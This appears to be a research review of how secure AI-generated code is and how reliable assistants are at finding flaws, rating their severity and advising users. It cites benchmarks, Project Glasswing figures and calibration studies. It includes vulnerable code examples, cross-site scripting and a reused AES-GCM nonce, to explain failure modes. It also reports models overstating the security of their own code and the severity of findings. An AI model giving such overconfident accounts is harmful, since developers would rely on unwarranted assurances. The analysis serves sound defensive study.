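Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that the company has repeated since 2025. In each of the 80 tasks, a model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The model can do this securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the code.

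In July 2026, Veracode found that models avoided weak cryptographic algorithms in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting in only 15% and log injection in 12%. (In log injection, an attacker forges log entries by putting line breaks into text that the program records.) The spring figures were all within one percentage point of these.

The type of flaw mattered more than anything else Veracode compared. In July, the gap between the best and worst flaw types was 75 points, compared with 18 points between the best and worst models (68% and 50%). The gap between languages fell in between, with Python at 63% and Java at 30%, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). This is good evidence for the premise of domain notices.

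Veracode's explanation is that a model can prevent SQL injection by copying one familiar pattern, a query that keeps the user's text separate from the commands. But to prevent cross-site scripting, it has to follow the user's text from where it enters the program to where it appears on a page, perhaps through several files.

The figures are less precise than they look. Each flaw type has only 20 tasks, and testing more models doesn't broaden that sample. Because each type has the same number of tasks, the overall pass rate should be the average of the four July rates, about 49%, but Veracode reports 56%. The overall and individual rates must be based on different results or weightings, so a change of a point or two means little.

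The security of AI-written code also varies by programming language. Veracode found that models usually prevent SQL injection, but that many did much worse at this in Java. A notice saying that an assistant is good at preventing SQL injection could therefore mislead a Java developer.

### Results for whole applications

In December 2025, the security company Tenzai tested five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Replit, Devin and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the older model. Each agent built the same three applications from identical prompts. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

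The agents did badly where no standard solution exists. They handled basic authorization well but made mistakes when the rules became more complex. Four of the five wrote code that let customers order a negative number of items, and three wrote code that accepted products with negative prices. All five introduced server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chooses, though Tenzai had designed one of the tasks to invite that mistake.

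DryRun Security's test, described by Help Net Security, supports the same conclusion. Three agents each built a family allergy tracker and a racing game, across 30 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review). DryRun found 143 security issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. Every agent's version of both applications had broken access control, usually a sensitive or destructive operation that anyone could trigger without logging in. Claude's version of the game had the same kind of flaw as the invoice function. The second pull request introduced it, and it was still there at the end.

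The agents often built a safeguard but didn't apply it everywhere. In the game, all three wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests, then left it off the live connection used for multiplayer. A developer who saw the login check in the code could easily assume it covered both.

These tests show that access-control flaws are common in applications that agents build, but not that an agent is more likely to get an access-control function wrong than a cryptographic one. An application might have 40 functions that need an ownership check and only one that encrypts anything. If the agent failed 10% of the time at both, a reviewer would find about 40 access-control flaws for every cryptographic one. The number of flaws helps a reviewer decide where to look in a finished application, but a notice on a single answer should be based on the failure rate.

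### Why the rankings disagree about cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is one of the worst results in Veracode's test and one of the best in Tenzai's. Chance can't explain this. Even if only 18% of such applications had an exploitable flaw, Tenzai would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 15, and Veracode's failure rate was 85%. (The 15 applications share three designs, so the true uncertainty is greater.)

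A better explanation is that the two companies tested different things. Suppose customers can add a note to an invoice, and the assistant writes this function to display it:

```python
def note_html(invoice):
    return "<p>" + invoice.note + "</p>"
```

If Ben saves a script as his note, the script runs in the browser of any employee who opens the page. A scanner can identify the flaw from the function alone, because the function puts Ben's text on the page without making it harmless.

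An agent that builds a whole application usually displays the note through a frontend framework, a library for building web pages. Frameworks such as React convert the characters that mark the start of a script into ordinary text, so the employee sees Ben's script but the browser doesn't run it. This appears to have happened in Tenzai's test. According to the summary of a talk at AppSec Day Israel, a security conference, the agents often failed to clean up users' input, but their proper use of frontend frameworks kept the flaws from being exploitable.

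Veracode measured how often a piece of code contains a dangerous pattern, and Tenzai measured whether an attacker could exploit one in the finished product. Either result can mislead, because a scanner may flag code that the rest of the application makes safe, and a tester may miss an attack that would work.

The failure rate that matters to a developer depends on the request. The 30-minute check described earlier is worthwhile if a missed flaw would take more than 44 minutes to deal with at a failure rate of 85%, or more than 208 minutes at 18%. The notice "I'm weak at preventing cross-site scripting" is too broad. "Check any code of mine that builds a web page by joining pieces of text" would be useful where the failure rate is 85% and would seldom appear where it is 18%.

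The companies' products may also have shaped their rankings. Veracode sells static analysis, which it describes as designed to follow data through a program, and AI-written code did worst in its tests on flaws whose detection requires following data. DryRun promotes its tool as better than competitors' at finding logic and authorization flaws, and it found many of them. This needn't involve dishonesty, since a company naturally tests for what it knows how to detect. But agreement between an independent test and a company's test deserves more weight than either company's ranking alone.

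### Cryptography involves several skills

Veracode's 87% for cryptography covers a single mistake, which is choosing a weak algorithm. A program can avoid that mistake and still be insecure. Suppose a developer asks for a function that encrypts invoices before storing them:

```python
KEY = b"invoice-secret-1"
NONCE = b"\x00" * 12

def encrypt_invoice(data):
    return AESGCM(KEY).encrypt(NONCE, data, None)
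```

The key is in the source code, so anyone who can read the code can copy it. The nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key, is always zero. AES-GCM itself is a sound modern algorithm, and a test that encrypts an invoice and decrypts it again would pass despite these flaws.

AES-GCM combines each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. The operation, XOR (written $\oplus$), cancels out when applied twice. If Ben's invoice $m_1$ and Alice's invoice $m_2$ share the same stream $k$, then combining the two encrypted texts $c_1$ and $c_2$ removes it:

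$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

Ben knows what his own invoice says, so if he obtains both encrypted texts, he can work out Alice's invoice without the key, at least up to the length of his own. Elsayed and colleagues add that reusing a nonce lets an attacker forge messages that AES-GCM accepts as genuine.

Assistants often make cryptographic mistakes. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao et al., 2026) tested seven models on 150 cryptographic tasks in Python. When the prompt didn't mention security, 74.2% of the programs had at least one flaw. The most common problem was missing authentication, such as encrypting data without a way to detect tampering. Mistakes with keys and nonces were also frequent. Prompts that spelled out good practice reduced the rate only to 71.7%, because they often prevented the mistake they named but left others in place.

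The 74.2% is probably a high estimate of the danger. The list of 58 weaknesses includes some that are hard to exploit, such as keeping a password in memory for too long. GPT-4o judged more than 15,000 programs, and human experts checked 210 of those judgments and agreed with 86%. The ranking of models is also odd. On neutral prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was judged flawed 90% of the time and a small Qwen model's only 54%. This may be because longer programs give the judge more to flag.

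Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) studied cryptographic code in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*. They asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security functions. Among the programs that compiled and used the right components, GPT-5.5 misused a component in 36.6% and Llama 3.3, an older open model, in 58.5%.

GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes with digital signatures, random numbers or public-key encryption. Its mistakes were concentrated in areas such as turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening encrypted connections. Llama 3.3's results varied even more, with mistakes in every program for six of the functions and in none for two. That range, from 0% to 100% within one model and one broad domain, is wider than the gap between Veracode's best and worst types of flaw. The results may understate what GPT-5.5 can do, because the researchers ran it without its reasoning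 mode. One author reviewed all the programs, so nobody measured whether a second reviewer would agree.

Elsayed and colleagues found that models' success also varied within encryption, depending on the algorithm. They asked three older models to write programs in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler, some using AES-GCM and others using a similar algorithm, ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. All 38 working programs from GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder used AES-GCM, while 15 of the 18 from Gemini 2.5 Pro used ChaCha20-Poly1305.

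The study's own analysis tool flagged 32 of the 56 working programs (57%). All 32 handled errors unsafely, so a malformed message could crash them. Only two of the 56 (3.6%) had a critical flaw. One reused a nonce, and the other had a key written into its code. CodeQL, a general-purpose scanner, found none of these problems and raised two false alarms. Studies that rely on such scanners could therefore make AI-written cryptography look safer than it is.

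The table shows what each result would mean for a developer deciding whether to run the 30-minute check.

| What counts as a flaw | Code tested | Share flawed | Check if a missed flaw costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws, such as a reused nonce | Rust, three older models | 3.6% | 1,050 minutes |
| Weak algorithm | Four languages, many models | 13% | 288 minutes |
| Known misuse of a security component | Java, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 102 minutes |
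| Critical flaws or unsafe error handling | Rust, three older models | 57% | 66 minutes |
| Any of 58 cryptographic weaknesses | Python, seven models | 74% | 51 minutes |

The studies used different languages and models, so definitions don't explain all of the variation. But they do explain the difference between the two Rust rows, which describe the same 56 programs. With the broadest definition, cryptography looks almost as risky as cross-site scripting in Veracode's test, where the threshold is 44 minutes. If an assistant used the 13% figure to reassure a developer about the invoice encryption function, it would be vouching for the choice of AES-GCM but not for the key or the nonce.

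### Changes to existing projects

Developers often ask agents to add a feature to a large existing project. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task uses a feature that a human developer wrote with a security flaw, and someone later fixed the flaw. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it, with only a general reminder to consider security. They then ran the project's ordinary tests and security tests based on the fix.

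An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57.0% of tasks, the highest rate, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best security result, 12.9%. In one example, the agent's rewritten password check worked but returned an answer sooner in some cases than in others, which could let an attacker learn which usernames existed.

These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because every SusVibes task is one that a human developer got wrong. They are more useful for comparing agents. Among working solutions, Kimi K2 was relatively good at cryptography and Gemini 3 Pro at access control, which is evidence against using the same notices for all assistants.

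The results also varied within access control. Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were secure in 33.3% of the tasks from developer tools and none of those from AI projects. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0% and 50%. Each percentage probably comes from only a few tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the type of application matters.

The benchmark also gives evidence on whether an agent can recognize the domain, which it must do before giving a notice. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet choose the relevant types of flaw from a list before writing any code. It picked 7.2 types per task on average, although only about one was correct, yet it still missed the correct type at least a third of the time. If the assistant turned each guess into a notice, developers would see about seven per task, most of them irrelevant. Broader categories would be easier to identify but would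 hide more of the variation in failure rates.

Telling the agent the right type of flaw didn't help much either. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

Newer models do considerably better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs commercial agents on tasks from the same benchmark. In April 2026, the best score for code that was both working and secure was 17.3% (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). The table shows results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), published that September.

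| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Haynes emphasizes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra raised the share of working code that is secure from roughly 30% to roughly 42%. But Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. Fable 5.1 produces code that is both working and secure more often than Opus 5 because more of its code works, not because its working code is more often secure.

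Some of the scores also depend on whether testers count memorized answers, which are possible because the original repairs are public. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports scores with and without them. When they are included, Opus 5 leads with 46.4%, against 41.3% for Fable 5.1. Endor Labs has also revised older results. For example, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.8% in April and 11.2% on a later version of the Endor Labs leaderboard. The improvement since April is too large for such revisions to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

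Another test found a similar gap between working and secure code. In July 2026, an independent researcher funded by the security company Checkmarx tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of their answers worked, but only 24% to 36% also avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for.

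Endor Labs' published scores combine all types of flaw, so they don't show whether the weak domains are catching up. Compagna describes three tasks from very different domains that only Fable 5.1 solved. In one, anyone on the network could read an error log without logging in. Before writing any code, the agent read how the server delivered files and noticed that this route bypassed the login check. The other two involved cross-site scripting and a memory error. Three examples can't establish a trend, but the error log task shows that the best agents can sometimes handle access control that depends on code in several files.

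### Which differences last

The strongest finding across studies is that assistants usually prevent SQL injection. SQL injection has one of the highest pass rates in Veracode's test, and Tenzai found no exploitable case of it. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried four ways of making AI-written code more secure. All four worked best on SQL injection, while missing input checks and missing limits on repeated requests were harder to fix. Results from developers who used Gemini fit this pattern, but the poor results in Java are an important exception.

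The evidence is also fairly good that models choose algorithms better than they handle keys. Models rarely chose weak algorithms in Veracode's test, but mistakes with keys were common in the Python and Java studies. DryRun found secrets written into the code in all three agents' versions of the game. The professional developers who used Copilot had similar trouble with encrypted connections.

Access control is harder to judge. Flaws are frequent in whole applications, but none of these studies gives a failure rate for access control that is fairly comparable to one for cryptography. The earlier example of an assistant that was right 90% of the time on cryptography and 50% on access control remains hypothetical.

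Veracode's ranking has changed slowly. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) gives a 2025 failure rate of about 86% for cross-site scripting, close to the 85% of July 2026. Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the pass rate for cross-site scripting had reached 18%, while the pass rates for weak cryptography and SQL injection had barely changed, at 87.4% and 83.7%.

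The overall pass rate still improved substantially for the first time in the October test, from 56% to 62%. Vonk notes that nearly all the gain came from one type of flaw. By elimination, that must be log injection, one of the two weakest types in July. Part of the change could be due to a different selection of models. Even so, a notice based on the July results could have been out of date within three months for one of the four types.

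A company can also change a failure rate without changing the model. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 short descriptions of common mistakes relevant to each task, and its rate of detected misuse fell from 36.6% to zero. The descriptions covered the mistakes the researchers later looked for, so the result is weak evidence about other flaws. Still, two products built on the same model could need different notices.

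A notice that describes a kind of mistake will probably stay accurate longer than one that gives a percentage or compares two models. For the invoice encryption function, an assistant could say, "I usually choose a sound algorithm, but check where the key is stored and whether each invoice gets a new nonce."

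## How reliable are assistants at assessing vulnerabilities and advising ordinary users?

Developers ask assistants to look for flaws in existing software, and people who have never programmed ask them how to choose a password or spot a scam. Failure rates for generated code don't measure how well assistants do either job.

### False alarms, missed flaws and clean reports

Suppose a developer gives an assistant the whole invoice application and asks whether it is secure. The assistant has to decide whether each suspicious piece of code contains a flaw, how severe each flaw is, and whether the application has other flaws.

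If the assistant wrongly reports that Ben can open Alice's invoice, the developer may lose half an hour but can discover the mistake by logging in as Ben and requesting the invoice. If the assistant misses a real flaw, the developer has no report to test. When the assistant does report a flaw, its hedge should therefore help the developer test it: "I saw this in the code but haven't run it. You can confirm it by logging in as Ben and requesting invoice 1041."

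"I found nothing" needs the strongest hedge, because it is easily taken as a claim about all the code at once. Suppose an application contains $k$ flaws and the assistant has a probability $d$ of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is

$$d^k$$

Even a reviewer with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would have only a 35% chance of finding all ten in an application with ten flaws. The reviewer would miss at least one in about two thirds of such applications.

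When few functions in a project are flawed, most of an assistant's alarms can be false even if it does well on a balanced test. Suppose an assistant flags 90% of flawed functions and 30% of sound ones. In a test where half the functions are flawed, 75% of its alarms are real. In a project with 50 flawed functions out of 1,000, it flags 45 flawed functions and 285 sound ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. A developer who has checked dozens of false alarms may stop reading them and miss the real ones.

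### How often reported flaws are real

A 30% false alarm rate is realistic for single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports rates from 15% to 46% for leading general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.7 called 65% of the samples vulnerable, although the paper's figures imply only about half were. The paper attributes this to security training data that leans towards vulnerable code. It also argues for specialized security models, one of which had the lowest rate, 9.7%.

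Assessing a single function is hard in one respect, because a check it seems to lack may be elsewhere in the program. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that read whole projects: two general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6), five specialized AI tools and four traditional scanners. The general agents found the largest share of 265 known flaws.

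The researchers then ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects. In a sample of 6,442 warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false alarms. That total includes warnings from the traditional scanners, but even the lowest false alarm share was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. In 63% of the false alarms, the tool misidentified the role of some point in the code, such as where dangerous data enters. Codex did much of the labelling even though it was one of the tools under test, and people checked samples.

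Anthropic (2026) reports a much better result from Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. It says that by November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings in open-source projects and judged 94.2% of them real. Both this result and those of the single-function tests can hold, because the tests measure how much sound code a model flags, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of reviewed reports that were real. A model that can run code can also try an attack and drop the report if the attack fails.

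The same program did far worse on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports and analysed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Even if the other nine prove real, only 15 of the 34 (44%) would be vulnerabilities.

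Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it probably has few flaws left. By the arithmetic above, that makes false alarms more common. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without an outside review. And it counts a bug as real even if it falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to resist), while a maintainer may not call such a bug a vulnerability. An assistant that promised 94% accuracy for every project would therefore have misled Stenberg.

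### A backlog of fixes is not an error rate

The security company VulnCheck has criticized Glasswing for producing few repairs. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. This percentage provides almost no evidence of how often the models were right.

Outside firms had not yet reviewed 31,590 of the findings. Poireault counts 4,866 findings in the ledger that had reached maintainers but had not been marked as fixed. A real flaw stays in that group until someone writes, tests and releases a fix, and many maintainers are volunteers. The number of fixes is also uncertain, since Anthropic gives a total of 629 on the ledger's accompanying dashboard.

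VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Duplicates are weak evidence of error, since a flaw that two people report is usually real, and Anthropic says it counts such flaws as real. The withdrawn findings are a better reason for doubt. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it partly valid and partly based on a misreading.

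These counts exclude flaws the models missed. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing's launch, at first found one low-severity vulnerability in curl. By November, Stenberg had confirmed six. The first scan had missed the others unless they were in newer code.

### The rapid change in 2026

An assistant's ability to find security flaws can change faster than people update notices about it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites the CyberGym benchmark, on which the best models scored under 20% in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

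CyberGym is an imperfect measure of how well models find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the benchmark gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to make the program crash. That is easier than finding a flaw in a large program without a description.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that the model's abilities were about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

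The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organizations were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in model usage credits, so the organizations may have found more flaws partly because they searched harder. A security startup also claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

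Disclosures continued to rise. In July, Epoch AI counted around 2,500 serious flaws, about five times the record before Mythos.

A notice from early 2025 that an assistant is poor at finding vulnerabilities would therefore have been badly out of date a year later. A warning against relying on clean reports would have stayed accurate for longer. If a model's chance of finding each of ten flaws rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of finding all ten rises from 0.1% to only 35%, so a clean report from the better model still doesn't mean that there are no flaws.

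### Severity ratings

Models are worse at judging how severe a flaw is than at judging whether it exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports May figures for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 1,587 of them real but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. So the model was wrong about the flaw's existence in 165 cases and overstated the severity of a real flaw in 493.

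Maintainers disagreed with Claude even more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Most severity ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor rates eight characteristics of a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data is exposed, and a fixed formula converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models score 240 reports that outside researchers had submitted to software vendors for a reward. With prompting, the best model chose the right severity level in 49.58% of cases, compared with 39.17% for always answering "medium". Most of the models were older,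 such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

When the models made mistakes, they usually scored severity too high. With every model and prompt, at least 45% of the scores were too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues explain that a high score needs only one plausible route for an attack, whereas a low score is "a claim of absence" that requires ruling out every worse route. Reports rarely contain enough information to do that, and the models tended to treat missing information as the worst case.

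In one report, the reporter showed that someone could change an account's email address without entering a password. A more recent model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. The researchers then restructured the report to separate what the reporter observed from what the reporter claimed, and the same model gave a score of 4.2.

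Accuracy also varied by type of flaw, but not in a way that suits a simple domain notice. Among the eleven types with at least five reports, the models were most accurate on the general access-control category, with a median of 62.5%, but missing authorization, which is also an access-control problem, was among the hardest. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since two published ratings disagreed on three of the four reports that the researchers studied closely.

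Some severity errors are better fixed by calculation than by hedging. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a small model wrote eight ratings, a score and a severity label for each flaw. The score followed from the ratings in only 3.4% of cases, and the label matched the score in 37.0%. When software calculated the severity from the model's ratings, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.5%.

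An assistant should therefore say how sure it is that a flaw exists separately from how sure it is of the flaw's severity. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a scanning tool that does something similar, giving both its confidence that a vulnerability is real and how severe it is. For the invoice flaw, an assistant might say, "Ben can open Alice's invoice. I ran the request and it worked. This is serious if customers can reach the page, but less so if only your billing staff can."

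### Advice for ordinary users

People without technical training often can't test the advice they receive. Someone who follows an assistant's steps for removing a virus has no easy way to tell whether the virus is gone.

In an early test in 2023, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about common misconceptions, such as the belief that a website is trustworthy if its address begins with "https". The chatbots rejected the misconceptions about 70% of the time, according to the summary in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Both chatbots have since changed so much that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

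Prakash and colleagues collected open-ended questions from the help pages of consumer organizations, government agencies and companies. Five security researchers spent six months rating GPT-4's answers to 900 questions against official sources. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% fully thorough, meaning nothing important was missing. Only 415 answers (46%) met both standards and were also relevant and direct.

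| Area | Questions | Fully accurate | Fully thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 19 | 89% | 63% |
| Software updates | 90 | 88% | 81% |
| Secure networks and Wi-Fi | 46 | 87% | 67% |
| Scams | 83 | 82% | 70% |
| Safe browsing | 50 | 80% | 68% |
| Passwords and other authentication | 449 | 69% | 69% |
| Antivirus | 163 | 61% | 59% |

GPT-4's weaker results on antivirus and authentication could come partly from the kind of question asked. Those two areas contained 81% of the questions about a particular product, platform or company, and GPT-4 did worse on such questions overall. Its answers were fully accurate, thorough and relevant 44% of the time when the question named a product or company, and 60% of the time when it didn't. It would therefore be better for an assistant to warn that it may have a product's menus wrong than to warn that it is weak on antivirus.

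The most common fault was wrong or incomplete steps, which the researchers recorded 169 times across GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. For example, Gemini told users to open "Preferences" in Apple's Safari browser, a menu item that no longer existed. The researchers checked Llama and Gemini only on questions where GPT-4 had fallen short, so neither has an overall score. GPT-4's answers to "how do I" questions were fully thorough only 57% of the time, compared with 72% for factual questions.

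The models gave outdated password advice in 65 answers. They recommended mixing character types and changing passwords regularly, which US government guidelines no longer support. They also overstated what some products do, for example by suggesting that a VPN, which encrypts a user's internet traffic, protects against phishing. All three models advised people to back up their files before removing malware, without warning that this could copy infected files.

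Tests of general security knowledge can miss such faults. The two benchmarks that Prakash and colleagues found closest to their subject, one on online privacy and one on technical topics such as cryptography, used multiple-choice questions. A model could correctly pick "a scam site can use https" from a list and still tell someone asking how to avoid phishing to look for the lock icon. In 2019, 58% of phishing addresses used https.

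Newer models seem to do much better. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 270 questions that real users had asked a chatbot, with each model answering every question ten times. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.5 averaged at least seven on 98% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. Two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, did so on 77% and 47%. Other AI models scored the answers using checklists that people had reviewed, so the 98% is not comparable with the experts' 73% for GPT-4.

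The questions covered nine areas, and the best model's average in each was between 8.59 and 8.95. For users of the best models, neither the choice of model nor the area now seems to matter much. A warning about Llama 4 would be more useful than one about an area such as account security.

Even answers that scored at least nine sometimes conflicted. When asked whether https makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one run that https guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Llama 4 answered 97.4% of the questions consistently, the most of any model, but was also the least accurate. If assistants based their hedges on agreement among repeated answers, Llama 4 could therefore give the fewest warnings, even though its users need them most.

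### Different doubts need different words

These errors have at least three sources: outdated facts, context the assistant doesn't have, and difficult reasoning about code. A hedge should make clear which of these applies.

| Source of doubt | What the assistant could say | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated facts | "Safari's menus change between versions, so this setting may have moved." | Apple's current instructions |
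| Missing context | "This flaw is serious if customers can reach the page." | An answer from whoever runs the system |
| Difficult reasoning | "I followed the customer number through four files and may have missed a way around the check." | A test or a second review |

A web search can often remove the doubt about Safari, and the commercial models that Kim, Wu and colleagues tested had web search turned on. But a search won't show who can reach a company's private billing page. The user might know that, but can't reasonably be expected to know whether the assistant understood the code.

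The source of the doubt also affects which kind of hedge can work. A model that learned an old menu layout may be completely confident in it, so a hedge that depends on the model's confidence in each answer would not appear. A notice that always accompanies instructions for particular products would still reach the user. Prakash and colleagues suggest that developers consider having assistants defer to official sources for such questions.

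When an assistant lacks context, it should ask a question or state the condition its advice depends on, because it can often name the missing fact. When the reasoning is difficult, it makes more sense to decide how much to hedge answer by answer, since some functions may be much harder to follow than others.

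## Can models tell when their own code is insecure?

Hedging each answer by confidence works only if a model tends to be less confident in its insecure code than in its secure code. In the most direct test of this, Siddiq and colleagues had three models write programs and state how likely each one was to be secure. All three greatly overestimated the security of their code. However, the scoring exaggerates their overconfidence, and the results don't show whether the models were any less confident in their less secure programs.

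The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants, but the difficulties in measuring confidence apply to newer models too.

### Stated confidence in 36,000 programs

The test used 100 Python tasks covering 45 types of flaw. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures (a setting that controls how much its output varies), or 12,000 programs in all. In a separate request, the model then estimated the probability that each program was secure. The researchers ran ordinary tests and exploit tests to check whether each program was secure.

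| Model | Secure programs | Average stated confidence | ECE, all programs | ECE, working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 47% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly all of these errors were overconfidence, and changing the temperature had almost no effect on them. A developer would have done better to ignore the models' stated confidence and use each model's overall share of secure programs. The stated confidence had Brier scores of 0.38, 0.26 and 0.37 (lower is better), while using that share for every program would have scored 0.12, 0.14 and 0.06.

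Token probabilities were even worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80 for the two models that supplied them. At the lowest temperature, 85.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure, and almost all of those had a confidence of 0.8 or more. The model assigned high probability to its own wording whether or not the code was safe.

Listing possible vulnerabilities before giving a number seemed to improve GPT-4o-mini's calibration, but mostly because the model stated low confidence in code that was nearly always insecure. With this method, its ECE fell from 0.55 at the lowest temperature to 0.09 at the second highest. At the highest temperature, its Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by stating 12% for every program.

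The method with an ECE near 0 used the test results themselves, which no assistant has when it answers. A task whose 20 programs are all secure or all insecure adds 0 to the method's Brier score, and an evenly split task adds 0.25. Even at the highest temperature, the average scores were only 0.02 to 0.03, so in most tasks the programs were nearly all secure or nearly all insecure.

In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 899 tasks and 12 models. For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, the model's other attempts at the same task and temperature were all insecure too. So if an assistant judges its invoice function by writing it again and looking for disagreement, it will usually find none, even if the ownership check is missing.

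### A mismatch between the question and the score

Siddiq and colleagues told each model to assume that its program passed the functional tests, and then asked how likely it was to be secure. But they scored every program that failed those tests as insecure. The model estimated

$$P(\text{no exploit succeeds} \mid \text{program works})$$

and the researchers compared its estimate with

$$P(\text{program works}) \times P(\text{no exploit succeeds} \mid \text{program works})$$

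Suppose an assistant writes ten invoice functions. Four of them work, and two of those four check who owns the invoice. If someone asks how likely each function is to be secure, assuming it works, the right answer is 50%. But only two of the ten count as secure, so an assistant that correctly answers 50% for each function gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3.

The effect was largest for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Only 14% of its programs worked, and about 44% of those were secure. If the model had stated 44% every time, it would have answered the question correctly on average and still had an ECE of 0.38, close to its actual 0.41. The same calculation gives an ECE of 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

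The last column of the table is therefore a fairer measure, because it leaves out programs that don't work. Siddiq and colleagues attribute its 31% to 39% lower ECE to running functional tests before asking for confidence, but at least part of the improvement comes from matching the score to the question the models were asked. The remaining ECE, 0.15 to 0.29, is large enough to mislead a developer.

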